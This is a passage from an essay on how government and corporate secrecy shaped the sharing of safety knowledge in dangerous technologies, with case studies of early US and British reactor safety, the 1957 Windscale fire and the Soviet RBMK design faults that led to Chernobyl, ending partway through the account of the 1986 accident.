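# How Secrecy Affects the Sharing of Safety Knowledge in Dangerous Technologies

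## Kinds of secrecy and kinds of safety knowledge

Governments and companies restrict what people may say about technologies that could do great harm, such as nuclear reactors, nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens, encryption and artificial intelligence (AI). A secrecy regime is the set of laws, contracts or customs that govern who may know or publish something. Such regimes exist mainly to keep dangerous knowledge from enemies, criminals and competitors, but they also restrict safety knowledge, meaning knowledge that helps people prevent or limit harm from a technology.

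Knowledge that helps people cause harm is hard to separate from knowledge that helps people prevent it, because one fact can do both. A report that a certain lock opens under a sharp blow is useful to burglars and to everyone who owns that lock. Publishing it informs both groups, but if the finder keeps quiet, the owners go on trusting the lock and a burglar may still discover the weakness alone. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a 2013 report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, uses the term "dual-use" for information or technologies that can both help and harm society. It warns that maximising security may set back public health and science, and that maximising scientific progress may create security risks. The problem has become pressing again with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given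 time. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential directive told US agencies to guard these models from foreign adversaries.

### Forms of secrecy

A government classifies information by marking it so that only cleared people with a need to know may see it. In the United States, the power to classify comes primarily from the President's constitutional authority and does not strictly require a statute (Congressional Research Service, 2022). Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009), sets the working rules. An official may classify only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced, and must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. Readers must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. If the official cannot set an earlier date for declassification,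 the information stays classified for ten years, or for up to 25 if it is sensitive enough. A few subjects, such as key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay secret longer.

Restricted Data is the US legal category for secret nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information in this category is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas an official must act to make other information secret. The category covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except for information the government has since released. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, stress that the doctrine would apply even to an undergraduate who worked out the physics alone.

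The current regulations are more cautious about classifying private work than that description suggests. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Energy Department presumes that new information meeting the definition of Restricted Data is secret until its classification director decides. But only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify information that a private person produced without a government contract, and they must do so in writing. Restricted Data is never declassified automatically on a set date, although the department reviews its classification guides at least every five years.

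Export controls require a licence to send goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreigners. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies such rules to many dual-use technologies. BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, which can happen in conversation, is legally an export to that person's country, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident. Research is exempt if the scientists intend to publish it and have accepted no secrecy conditions. Anything already in print is also exempt, though BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* notes an exception for encryption code.

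Pre-publication review requires authors to submit a manuscript to an authority before publishing it. Employees of US intelligence agencies take on this duty by signing a nondisclosure agreement. The duty lasts for life and covers fiction as well as nonfiction (Casey 2015, *Columbia Law Review*). The Supreme Court upheld the lifelong duty in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), and a federal appeals court accepted the agencies' current review systems in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021).

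A national-security review of a research project's papers can also restrict discussion among the researchers. The Congressional Research Service points out that if the government requires such a review, the project no longer counts as "fundamental research", which is exempt from export control. A foreign member of the laboratory may then need a licence to hear the results. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) had tried to set a simpler rule for federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories. It told agencies to leave such research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify it where national security required control.

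Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. The Commissioner for Patents must issue an order whenever the head of an interested agency considers disclosure detrimental to national security, according to *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). The order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces USPTO figures, lists 6,471 orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. The USPTO had imposed 356 of them that year, none on private inventors, though 25 private inventors had received orders the year before.

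Those inventors get little warning. Nestor (2026) reports in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the current list of sensitive topics is classified. The last readable version dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats. An applicant can petition against an order but may have to argue without knowing what caused it. Few such disputes reach a court.

Company confidentiality rests on contracts and trade-secret law. An employee or business partner promises not to disclose certain things, and the company largely decides what the promise covers. No official has to find that disclosure would damage anyone, and the contract may have no end date. Company secrecy can also trigger government export controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a firm that shares its technology with a university on condition that nobody publishes it.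 The university may then need an export licence before showing that technology to a foreign researcher.

Two further practices try to share a finding while limiting its misuse. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first tells those who can repair it, then tells the public after a set time or after the repair. The practice rests more on custom and agreement than on statute, so it depends on the parties trusting each other to keep to the timetable. Tiered access means publishing a result but giving its hazardous details only to vetted people, usually under an agreement not to pass them on. The Congressional Research Service lists several practical difficulties with this approach. Somebody has to define which details are hazardous, store them, judge each applicant (including researchers who enter the field years later), punish leaks, and get the material across borders to foreign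 scientists with a legitimate use for it. The US government already vets scientists who handle certain dangerous pathogens, and the Service suggests this as a possible model.

### Kinds of safety knowledge

Safety knowledge can be about discovered hazards, accidents and near misses, protective methods, or the results of testing safeguards. The person who has any of these kinds of knowledge is seldom the one who needs it most.

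A hazard found is a weakness that somebody has noticed, ideally before it does any damage, such as a design fault in a reactor or a quick way to break a code. The designer or a researcher usually knows first, but the regulator and everyone who runs the same design also need to know. Attackers can use this knowledge directly, so American law allows some of it to be kept secret. The White House's 2009 order lists the vulnerabilities of systems and installations relating to national security among the subjects that officials may classify. The Code of Federal Regulations goes further for nuclear weapons and presumes that their vulnerabilities to sabotage or unauthorised use are secret.

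Equipment operators hold most records of accidents and near misses (events that could have become accidents but did not). Designers need these records, and so do other operators of similar equipment, because serious accidents are rare and one operator may never see enough of them to recognise a pattern. An attacker probably gains little from most such reports, so the motive for withholding them is more likely to be embarrassment, liability or fear of public alarm. The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide error or prevent embarrassment. This is a good rule, but outsiders can hardly check why a document was classified when they have never seen it. The order also lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something new that meets the test for secrecy, as a pooled record of accidents at a sensitive facility could well do.

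Protective methods are devices and procedures that make a technology less dangerous, such as a lock on a weapon or a way of containing a virus. The most advanced developer tends to have the best ones, but everyone who handles the technology needs them. That can include a rival government, since an accident with its weapons may harm people far beyond its borders. For nuclear weapons, the Code of Federal Regulations presumes that detailed designs are secret, but that the presence of certain safety features, such as explosives that do not easily go off by accident, is open information. A foreign engineer may therefore learn that a safer weapon is possible without learning how to build one.

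The company, contractor or government laboratory that runs or commissions a safeguard test holds the results, but the people who rely on the safeguard need them, including customers, regulators and nearby residents. A failed test reveals a weakness that defenders can repair or attackers can exploit. Sharing a passed test is less dangerous, but outsiders have little reason to believe the result unless they can also see how hard the testers tried to defeat the safeguard.

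Several rules make allowances for safety. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids officials to use nuclear secrecy to withhold information "bearing solely on" the environment or on public or worker health and safety. A worker's radiation dose might qualify, but a fault that could make a weapon explode in a fire might not, because it bears on weapon design as well as public safety. The rule may therefore not cover the most serious cases. The 2009 order lets an agency head disclose classified information to uncleared people when an emergency poses an imminent threat to life. This could help firefighters responding to an accident, but it does much less for engineers who might have prevented the accident years earlier.

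The need-to-know rule has a further weakness when applied to safety, because someone inside the system must recognise who needs a particular fact. This is fairly easy for a military plan, which names the units involved. But the people at risk from a newly found hazard may work in another industry or country, and they cannot ask for a report they do not suspect exists.

### Technical terms that several cases share

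A chain reaction is a series of fissions in which each one sets off more. A neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium-235, and the split releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a reactor running at steady power, one neutron from each fission, on average, causes another fission. If the average stays above one, the reaction grows, and in a bomb it grows enormously within about a millionth of a second. A moderator is a material used to slow neutrons, because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. Water, heavy water and graphite (a form of carbon) can all be used as moderators. A good moderator slows neutrons without absorbing many of them.

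A cipher uses a secret number, called the key, to turn a message into unreadable text and back again. Key length is the number of bits, or binary digits, in the key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

In older ciphers, both parties need the same secret key and must share it safely beforehand. Public-key encryption removes that need by using two linked keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The security comes from a mathematical operation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. An attacker tries to factor the product instead of trying every key, so public keys based on factoring have to be much longer than the keys of ordinary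 ciphers.

### Four questions, and why the evidence is lopsided

A reactor fault and a weak cipher have little in common technically, but for both we can ask what the holder withheld, who needed it, how long they went without it, and what consequences can be traced to the withholding.

The third question needs care because a fact can reach reactor operators within months and historians only after forty years. The delay in reaching operators matters far more for safety. The fourth question is the hardest because an accident that follows a period of secrecy may not have been caused by it. To blame the secrecy, one has to show that someone did not know the fact, had no other way of learning it, and could have used it to prevent the harm.

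Even careful answers to these questions will be lopsided, because the known cases tend to make secrecy look worse than it was. When secrecy contributes to a disaster, there are often victims and an inquiry, and someone eventually opens the files. But if a potential attacker gives up because they lack one detail, the agency that withheld it is unlikely to find out.

Some costs of secrecy are invisible too. In the 2021 appeal over pre-publication review, the court accepted that authors who censored themselves had suffered enough injury to bring a case, according to a summary by MTSU (Middle Tennessee State University). Nobody can count the warnings that such authors never wrote, and there is no obvious way to tell which of these gaps in the record is larger.

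The benefits of secrecy can occasionally be observed. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount how physicists outside Germany, reportedly led by the Hungarian Leo Szilard, began to withhold their papers for fear of a German atomic bomb. From early 1940, before any government had imposed nuclear secrecy, they withheld several results. The most important was probably a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which indicated that graphite would make an excellent moderator. German scientists made similar measurements, but got them wrong and rejected graphite. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough for key experiments.

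This is about as good as evidence of a successful secret gets, because the paper is known, a rival was working on the same question, and the rival made a documented mistake that the paper might have corrected. It still isn't proof. The history that Mark and Scher quote says only that the German programme "might have been significantly different", and nobody can know whether German physicists would have trusted the paper's number over their own.

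The inference is even weaker for nuclear secrecy since the war. Mark and Scher suggest that its success "may be indirect", and point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945 and that there are no widely publicised reports of a non-state group having one. But they also note that a bomb requires infrastructure on a scale that governments could supply. The record would look much the same if this infrastructure, rather than secrecy, had been the real obstacle.

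## Reactor safety in the United States and Britain under atomic secrecy, 1946 to 1958

A state that wants plutonium bombs needs reactors, because uranium inside a running reactor slowly turns into plutonium. The United States built three large reactors for this purpose at Hanford, Washington, during the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress wrote to protect the secret of the bomb, therefore covered reactors too. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early American reactor regulation, the Act gave the government a monopoly on reactors and their fuel, under a new civilian agency called the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act also created the category of Restricted Data, required a security investigation of everyone who worked for the AEC or its contractors, and left very little room for cooperation with other countries.

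At first this secrecy probably did little harm to safety in the United States, since the government owned every reactor there and the people who ran them had clearances. It was a bigger obstacle for electricity companies that hoped to build reactors. In October 1947 David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, told a business audience in Detroit that secrecy ruled out private initiative for the time being. But he let a group of executives look at classified work, and after a year they recommended that the AEC publish more. From January 1951 companies could get some of their engineers cleared to study reactor data and propose designs. Uncleared professors, town officials and foreign designers still had no way to see that data.

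### The Reactor Safeguard Committee

In June 1947 the AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a small group of cleared experts, to judge how dangerous each planned reactor would be. The physicist Edward Teller chaired it for six years. Other industries had learned safety largely from their accidents, but Teller thought that one reactor accident could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper". The committee asked each reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and add equipment to prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they found one that was plausible, they rejected the designers' analysis. The committee's first engineer objected that safeguards should rest on experience rather than theory, and resigned after one meeting, citing other duties.

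Such a procedure depends on the imagination of the people who carry it out, and the clearance rules kept their number small. The committee met only twenty times between 1947 and 1953. The AEC did not ask it how to weigh safety against the rest of the programme, and the main overseer outside the agency was a committee of eighteen members of Congress. Still, the experts' criteria were strict. Teller's friends called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention", and the AEC's general counsel later credited those criteria for the agency's good safety record.

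The committee also lacked data that nobody had. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the committee's alarm about a possible explosive runaway at Hanford. In 1950 the members said they would worry less if someone could show that the chance of a disaster was only one in a million. General Electric, which ran Hanford, had too little operating experience and computing power to produce a credible figure. Secrecy was not the main obstacle, because pooling records with British and Canadian operators would have added only a few years of experience with a few reactors, far too little to establish odds of one in a million.

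By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

exclusion radius in miles = 0.01 × √(thermal power in kilowatts)

The members assumed that half of the reactor's fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, would escape in a cloud. They allowed for weather and evacuation time. A person at the edge of the zone would still receive a whole-body dose of 300 roentgens, which Mazuzan and Walker call extremely severe.

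| Thermal power | Exclusion radius | Area inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kW | 0.3 miles | 0.3 square miles |
| 10,000 kW | 1 mile | 3 square miles |
| 3,000,000 kW | 17 miles | 940 square miles |

The area that had to be free of residents grew in direct proportion to the reactor's power. A small research reactor could fit on a large campus, and the government had plenty of desert for its larger reactors. But a power station that produces 1,000 megawatts of electricity needs about 3,000 megawatts of heat, so it would have required some 940 square miles without residents. Utilities wanted their stations close to the cities they served because transmission lines were expensive.

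The solution was to put the reactor in a building strong and tight enough to hold whatever escaped from it. The rule had been based on the early government reactors, which had no such building. General Electric's designers set the precedent in the early 1950s with a large steel shell around a reactor at West Milton, New York, less than thirty miles from Schenectady, Troy and Albany. Almost every later American power reactor had some form of containment. In 1956 the AEC approved a site at Indian Point, only 24 miles from New York City, for a reactor with double containment.

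Secrecy and caution went together in this case. A closed government committee could insist that reactors be built far from people, and opening the industry brought them closer. Whether that made the public less safe depends on how well the containment buildings would have worked, which nobody had tested in a real accident.

### What the United States published after 1954

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under licence and provided for the release of Restricted Data they would need. It also declared that the spread of technical information should be encouraged, to allow "free interchange of ideas and criticism". But the AEC now had to both promote and regulate the new industry. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that unnecessary regulation would kill atomic power at birth. An agency with that worry has a reason to withhold bad news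 even when no enemy could use it.

The first large release came in August 1955, at a United Nations conference in Geneva. The United Nations published the papers in sixteen volumes as *Proceedings of the International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy* (1956). *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, a paper by McCullough, Mills and Teller, set out much of what the American experts had worked out in secret. Rogers McCullough chaired the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had replaced Teller's committee in 1953.

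It explained, for example, why a reactor can melt after it has been switched off. The fission products go on giving off heat, which the authors put at

P = 0.07 × P₀ × t^(−0.2)

where P₀ is the normal power and t is the time in seconds since shutdown, for t of one second or more. A reactor that normally produces 250,000 kW of heat would still produce 17,500 kW after one second and about 1,800 kW after a day. If the cooling failed, that could be enough to melt the fuel. McCullough and colleagues therefore recommended emergency cooling, and gas-tight buildings in case it did not work. They were frank about the stakes. Even if an accident killed nobody, they wrote, the authorities might have to evacuate a large city or abandon a major source of water.

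In 1957 the AEC went further and published an estimate of how bad a reactor accident could be. Congress was considering government insurance for nuclear plants and wanted to know what it might have to pay. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York did the study, WASH-740. In the worst case it considered, the reactor would lose its cooling water, the emergency cooling and containment would also fail, and the accident would kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. After polling experts, the AEC called the probability "exceedingly low", around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

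Opponents of nuclear power quoted WASH-740 for years, and the AEC came to see refuting it as a priority. In 1964 Congress's atomic energy committee asked for an update. AEC officials hoped that better safety equipment would improve the estimates, but they worried that a pessimistic report would make it hard to win public acceptance. According to Wellock, Brookhaven's new estimates were worse because reactors had grown and held more fission products.

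The AEC then tried to soften the result by calculating how unlikely such an accident was. One contractor, working from very limited data, could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in every 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a country with 1,000 reactors might have two a year. A second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year, and AEC staff considered these estimates useless.

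The AEC did not publish the update. It refused requests for it from opponents of nuclear power and then from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, but promised Gravel an entirely new study instead. Staff had made no progress on that study by the end of 1971. Wellock points out that the update "was not released to the public, but it was not secret". The AEC kept the results in its files without classifying them.

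The engineers who could have made reactors safer knew about the update, because they or their colleagues had written it. The AEC withheld it from residents near the plants, critics and legislators who had to decide where reactors should go and how much risk to accept. It is hard to connect any accident to their ignorance. The AEC may even have kept quiet partly because it had learned from publishing WASH-740 how much a frank estimate could hurt it.

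Some information also remained formally secret after the 1954 Act. In *Secrecy and nuclear power* (1981), Cochran, a physicist at an environmental group, gave the example of plutonium from ordinary power reactors. Most people outside government believed it was unsuitable for bombs. The United States had tested a weapon made from it, but did not tell the public until 1977. Governments had meanwhile been planning to separate this plutonium from used fuel and recycle it, and anyone trying to judge the danger of those plans needed to know the test result.

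### The Windscale fire

Britain had built two reactors, called piles, at Windscale on the northwest coast of England to make plutonium for its own bombs. They used graphite as the moderator, and fans blew air through their cores to cool them. The hot air then went up a chimney.

Graphite in a reactor gradually stores energy. Ragheb (2017), in *Windscale Accident*, explains that neutrons knock carbon atoms out of their places in the crystal, and each displaced atom holds extra energy. The total is called Wigner energy. When the graphite gets warm enough, the atoms slip back and release the energy as heat, which can warm the neighbouring graphite and set off more releases. To prevent a large, sudden release, the Windscale operators regularly shut the pile down and then warmed the graphite on purpose by briefly running the chain reaction at low power.

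The operators shut down Pile No. 1 for this procedure on 7 October 1957. After the first nuclear heating, they decided that the graphite needed a second and heated it again. Sun reports that the inquiry board later asked a staff member whether this had been the right decision. He replied that they had reheated the pile several times before "with no serious ill effects".

This time the core caught fire. Radioactive material, including iodine, caesium and strontium, escaped up the chimney on 10 and 11 October. Tom Tuohy, a senior manager at the site, led the firefighting. The crew pumped water into the core, and the fire died down after he also had the cooling air shut off. Because iodine that falls on grass gets into cows' milk, the authorities destroyed the milk from 200 square miles of countryside, according to *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* (Flynn, 2023).

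A committee led by Sir William Penney, the director of Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, held a quick inquiry at Windscale from 17 to 25 October 1957. It interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, then submitted its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957* to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran the site.

The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, decided not to publish the full report. On 8 November 1957 he told Parliament that he was anxious to give "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957). He instead offered a White Paper with a "less technical version" of the findings, which Penney's committee had prepared. The full report did not become public until 1988.

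Macmillan had just returned from Washington, where he had repaired relations with the United States after the Suez crisis of 1956 and was seeking renewed cooperation on nuclear weapons. Sun writes that Penney's report linked the fire to the effort to make material for a megaton bomb, which would have been awkward to publish then. Lowry (2017), a critic of the nuclear industry, goes further and says that British officials covered up the causes and let the Americans think that Tuohy's staff were to blame. He relies on a newspaper obituary of Tuohy for this, so the accusation is less well supported than the dates of these events. In July 1958 the two governments signed an agreement to resume exchanging information on nuclear weapons.

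The Atomic Energy Authority had the full report from the start and could use it on its other reactors. Foreign operators of graphite reactors had only the White Paper. They may have missed useful technical detail, but none of these accounts links a later accident to the White Paper's omissions. The Windscale staff had the clearest grievance, because they could not cite the full findings when others blamed them.

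### Would American data have prevented the fire?

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 may have contributed to the 1957 Windscale fire. The United States had run graphite reactors since 1942, and the Act largely cut Britain off from that experience just before it designed its own. With American measurements of how irradiated graphite behaves, British engineers might have chosen another way to cool the piles, or installed better instruments for monitoring the graphite as it warmed.

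The general danger was already public by 1957. At Geneva in 1955, McCullough and colleagues had used an air-cooled graphite reactor as their simplest example of a dangerous chemical reaction. They described how overheated uranium could melt and heat the graphite next to it until both burned in the cooling air. Unless someone shut off the air, much of the reactor could burn, and the exhaust would spread fission products over the surrounding area. This scenario is close to what happened at Windscale, although it starts with hot fuel and does not mention energy stored in the graphite. They also suggested fuelling such reactors with uranium oxide rather than uranium metal, because the oxide has already reacted with oxygen.

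The operators already knew about the stored energy, since they had released it several times. Their experience may have harmed them, because each success made the next reheating look routine. They may have lacked more detailed knowledge, such as how much energy remained in different parts of the core and how fast they could safely warm those parts. The Americans may not have been able to supply this, because the reactors at Hanford were cooled by water and the air-cooled ones at Oak Ridge and Brookhaven were much smaller than the Windscale piles.

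Advice that arrived in 1947 could have changed the design of the piles. By 1955 they were running and the government wanted their plutonium, so it would have had to weigh any warning against the production schedule. It is therefore unproven that shared data would have prevented the fire, though early access would probably have made it less likely. The Act may have done more damage indirectly, because Britain hurried to make its own plutonium once it could no longer count on American help.

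### The case for early secrecy

The best argument for the 1946 Act is that reactor data were also weapons data. The graphite measurement that physicists withheld in 1940 was an early example, and the overlap continued after the war. In 1950 the Monsanto Chemical Company proposed reactors that would produce electricity for customers and plutonium for the government, and most of the other companies in the AEC's study programme designed theirs to do the same. Publishing the plans for such a power station would have shown others how to build a plant that produced plutonium.

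Later events give this argument some support. Cochran, who wanted far more openness, notes that India used American heavy water to produce the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. That was a shipment of material rather than a leak of information, but it shows that civilian cooperation could serve a weapons programme.

Secrecy seems to have done only modest harm inside the United States. In 1955 McCullough and colleagues wrote that no runaway reactor had yet killed anyone, although they attributed this to luck. American operators generally had access to what the AEC knew about their reactors, unlike the Soviet operators at Chernobyl three decades later.

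The argument for secrecy is weaker after August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb. By then the main rival evidently knew how to run a production reactor, yet the strict rules lasted another five years and continued to shut out Britain, an ally whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project. Mark and Scher, who see the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, base their case on the bomb and do not consider how the same law affected reactor safety.

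The argument also applies to only part of what the AEC withheld. A rival could have used details of fuel, graphite and plutonium extraction, but the Geneva paper contained little of that. It explained how reactors fail and how to limit the damage, which is mostly useful to people who already have a reactor. The AEC could probably have released much of this material years earlier, at least to Britain, without revealing much about how to make a bomb.

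## Soviet reactor faults kept from operators before Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. It was an RBMK, a large Soviet reactor that used graphite as its moderator and boiling water as its coolant. Soviet designers knew that the design had two dangerous faults, but the engineers who ran the reactors did not understand how dangerous they were. In *Chernobyl* (1992), Alexander Shlyakhter, who had been a reactor physicist in Leningrad, and Richard Wilson, a physicist at Harvard, called the accident the inevitable outcome of bad design, bad management and bad communication, and argued that secrecy lay behind much of the failure.

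Most of the evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its report *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, corrected an account its advisers had published in 1986. It also reprinted a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which had compared the design documents with the safety rules of the time.

### The two faults

If each fission in a reactor causes on average k further fissions, the reactivity is

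ρ = (k − 1) / k

Reactivity, written ρ, is zero at steady power and positive when power is rising. A small fraction of the neutrons, called β and well under one per cent, emerge seconds after the fission. This delay makes a reactor controllable. If ρ exceeds β, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, too fast for anyone to respond.

The first fault was that steam increased the reactor's power. In an RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons, and the main effect of the cooling water was to absorb some of them. Steam absorbed fewer, so when water boiled, the power rose and made more steam. The designers had calculated that if a reactor lost all its water, the reactivity would rise to 2β and then fall below zero, so the reactor would shut itself down. Later calculations put the effect at about +5β. Measurements begun in 1973 at the Leningrad power station showed that the steam effect grew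 as the fuel aged and the staff removed extra absorbers from the core, from −0.22β with 211 absorbers to +5.1β with 32. The designers accepted this because fewer absorbers let the fuel last longer, which made the electricity cheaper.

The second fault was in the control rods. Most had a neutron-absorbing section with a graphite section hanging beneath it. When operators pulled such a rod all the way up, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so when the rod started down and the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, the reactivity there briefly rose. The absorbing section followed, but a rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

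Both faults became worse when few rods were left in the core. Operators tracked this with the "operating reactivity margin", the number of rods' worth of absorption still inside. Calculations after the accident showed that an emergency shutdown reduced reactivity strongly when the margin was about 30 rods, but by less than β in the first six seconds when it was 15. With a margin of seven, reactivity stayed positive for the first eight seconds, so the shutdown system sped up the reaction.

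The operating rules required staff to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15 rods. But they described the margin as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, and did not indicate that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

### Leningrad, 1975

The first serious warning came at the first RBMK, Unit 1 at Leningrad, on 30 November 1975. Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), in *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, reconstruct the night mostly from the memoirs of people who worked there. An operator disconnected the wrong turbine generator, and the reactor shut down. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. The shift wanted the generator back online quickly, so they pulled out nearly all the control rods to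 overcome the xenon. Power rose in only one region of the core, which overheated. A fuel channel burst, and an estimated 137,000 to 1.5 million curies of radioactive material escaped. The plant had to unload almost a hundred damaged fuel assemblies.

The Leningrad station belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also ran the nuclear weapons programme and had a deliberately uninformative name. The ministry itself investigated the accident. The Ministry of Power was preparing to run the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, but Yusov and colleagues write that its representatives could neither join the inquiry nor read its papers. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, came to the control room the day after the accident and asked to see the shift log. The staff refused because the director had forbidden them to share it with employees of the Ministry of Power.

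The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel, but the inquiry's recommendations suggest that its members did not believe this. In 1976 a ministry commission asked for further study of the steam effect and recorded the view of the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, that the RBMK needed an additional, faster shutdown system, but nobody installed one before 1986. The Soviet ministry gave other operators a wrong cause, whereas Macmillan, who withheld the full Windscale report in 1957, at least published a shorter version of its findings.

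Memoirs written decades later are weak evidence for details such as the refused log. But the Shteynberg commission, which had access to official papers, also found that the people in charge of other RBMK plants never learned the real causes. The IAEA concluded that the Chernobyl staff did not know them either.

Other plants did receive some of the safety improvements that followed the Leningrad accident. According to Yusov and colleagues, the ministry added control rods and automatic local controls, and introduced the 15-rod minimum. The Chernobyl operators therefore had a rule that came out of the accident, but no account of the accident to explain it. Operators would more readily break the rule if they thought it was for spreading power evenly than if they knew the emergency shutdown might not work without it.

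By 1980, the institute that designed the reactor had written down part of the missing explanation. It reported that a smaller margin made the steam effect more positive, and that the reactor's output could become extremely uneven at low power. The operating rules did not change to reflect either finding.

### Chernobyl Unit 1, 1982

Fuel failed in Unit 1 at Chernobyl on 9 September 1982, and radioactive material escaped. The KGB, the Soviet security service, reported on it the next day. The Wilson Center Digital Archive (1982), which holds a translation of the report, notes that the authorities classified information about the accident. Ukraine's security service released related files in 2021. According to its summary, quoted in Kyiv Post's *SBU releases part of classified documents about Chornobyl disaster*, the KGB report ended with measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors".

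Engineers at Chernobyl must have known in 1982 that something had gone wrong at their plant, but it is less clear what staff at other plants heard. The IAEA found that the 1982 accident and the one at Leningrad led to very limited changes, if any, in design or operating practice. The 1982 accident is weaker evidence than Leningrad of the harm from secrecy, because nothing suggests that it revealed the fault in the rods.

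KGB files show that warnings about the plant reached powerful people. *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl* (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, 1979) reproduces a secret letter from February 1979 in which KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told the Communist Party's Central Committee about bad building work on the second unit. Foundation pillars stood up to 150 millimetres out of line, and a deputy director had ordered workers to bury damaged waterproofing. The Central Committee filed the letter away. In August 1984, KGB colonel Turko passed on specialists' opinion that Chernobyl's reactors were unreliable and had structural flaws that could lead to contamination (Turko, 1984).

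On this evidence, the government did not foresee the explosion, though these letters can give that impression. The misplaced pillars in the second unit had nothing to do with how the fourth exploded. The files show that the KGB collected safety information and sent it to political leaders, who could not judge it technically. Operators at other plants, who could have judged it, had no way to see it.

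### The rod effect, 1983

While starting up two new reactors in November and December 1983, physicists found by experiment that inserting the control rods could add reactivity. The reactors were Unit 1 at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4, which exploded 29 months later.

This finding was known within the industry. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute wrote that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might increase the reactivity, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It asked for better rods, a new analysis of accidents, and an interim limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. In February 1984 the chief design organisation told all the RBMK plants that it intended to set this limit at 150 rods and require operators to keep the others at least half a metre inside the core.

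The proposed limit never entered the operating rules, the designers did not change the rods, and nobody explained the danger to the operators. According to the IAEA, many people apparently believed that the conditions that would make the rods dangerous would never occur. The limit was also too weak. The Shteynberg commission calculated that a reactor could have complied with it while its margin was only three to five rods.

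Ignalina fits the secrecy argument badly because every plant received a letter more than two years before the accident. But the letter announced a future restriction, and a busy manager could reasonably wait for it to arrive. Operators needed a much plainer warning that the emergency button could make the power rise when too few rods were in the core.

### The night of 26 April

The test at Unit 4 was meant to find out whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. At 00:28 the reactor's power fell unexpectedly from 500 megawatts of heat to 30 or less. As in Leningrad, xenon built up and the operators withdrew control rods to overcome it. They reached about 200 megawatts, below the 700 in the test plan, and went ahead with the test.

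At 01:22:30 the reactivity margin was equivalent to about eight control rods. The operators did not have this number, which specialists calculated from a magnetic tape after the accident. The test began at 01:23:04, and for half a minute nothing required the operators to intervene. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the Shteynberg commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms for rising power went off. Six seconds after that, another alarm indicated that a fuel channel had burst. The control rods had stopped about halfway down.

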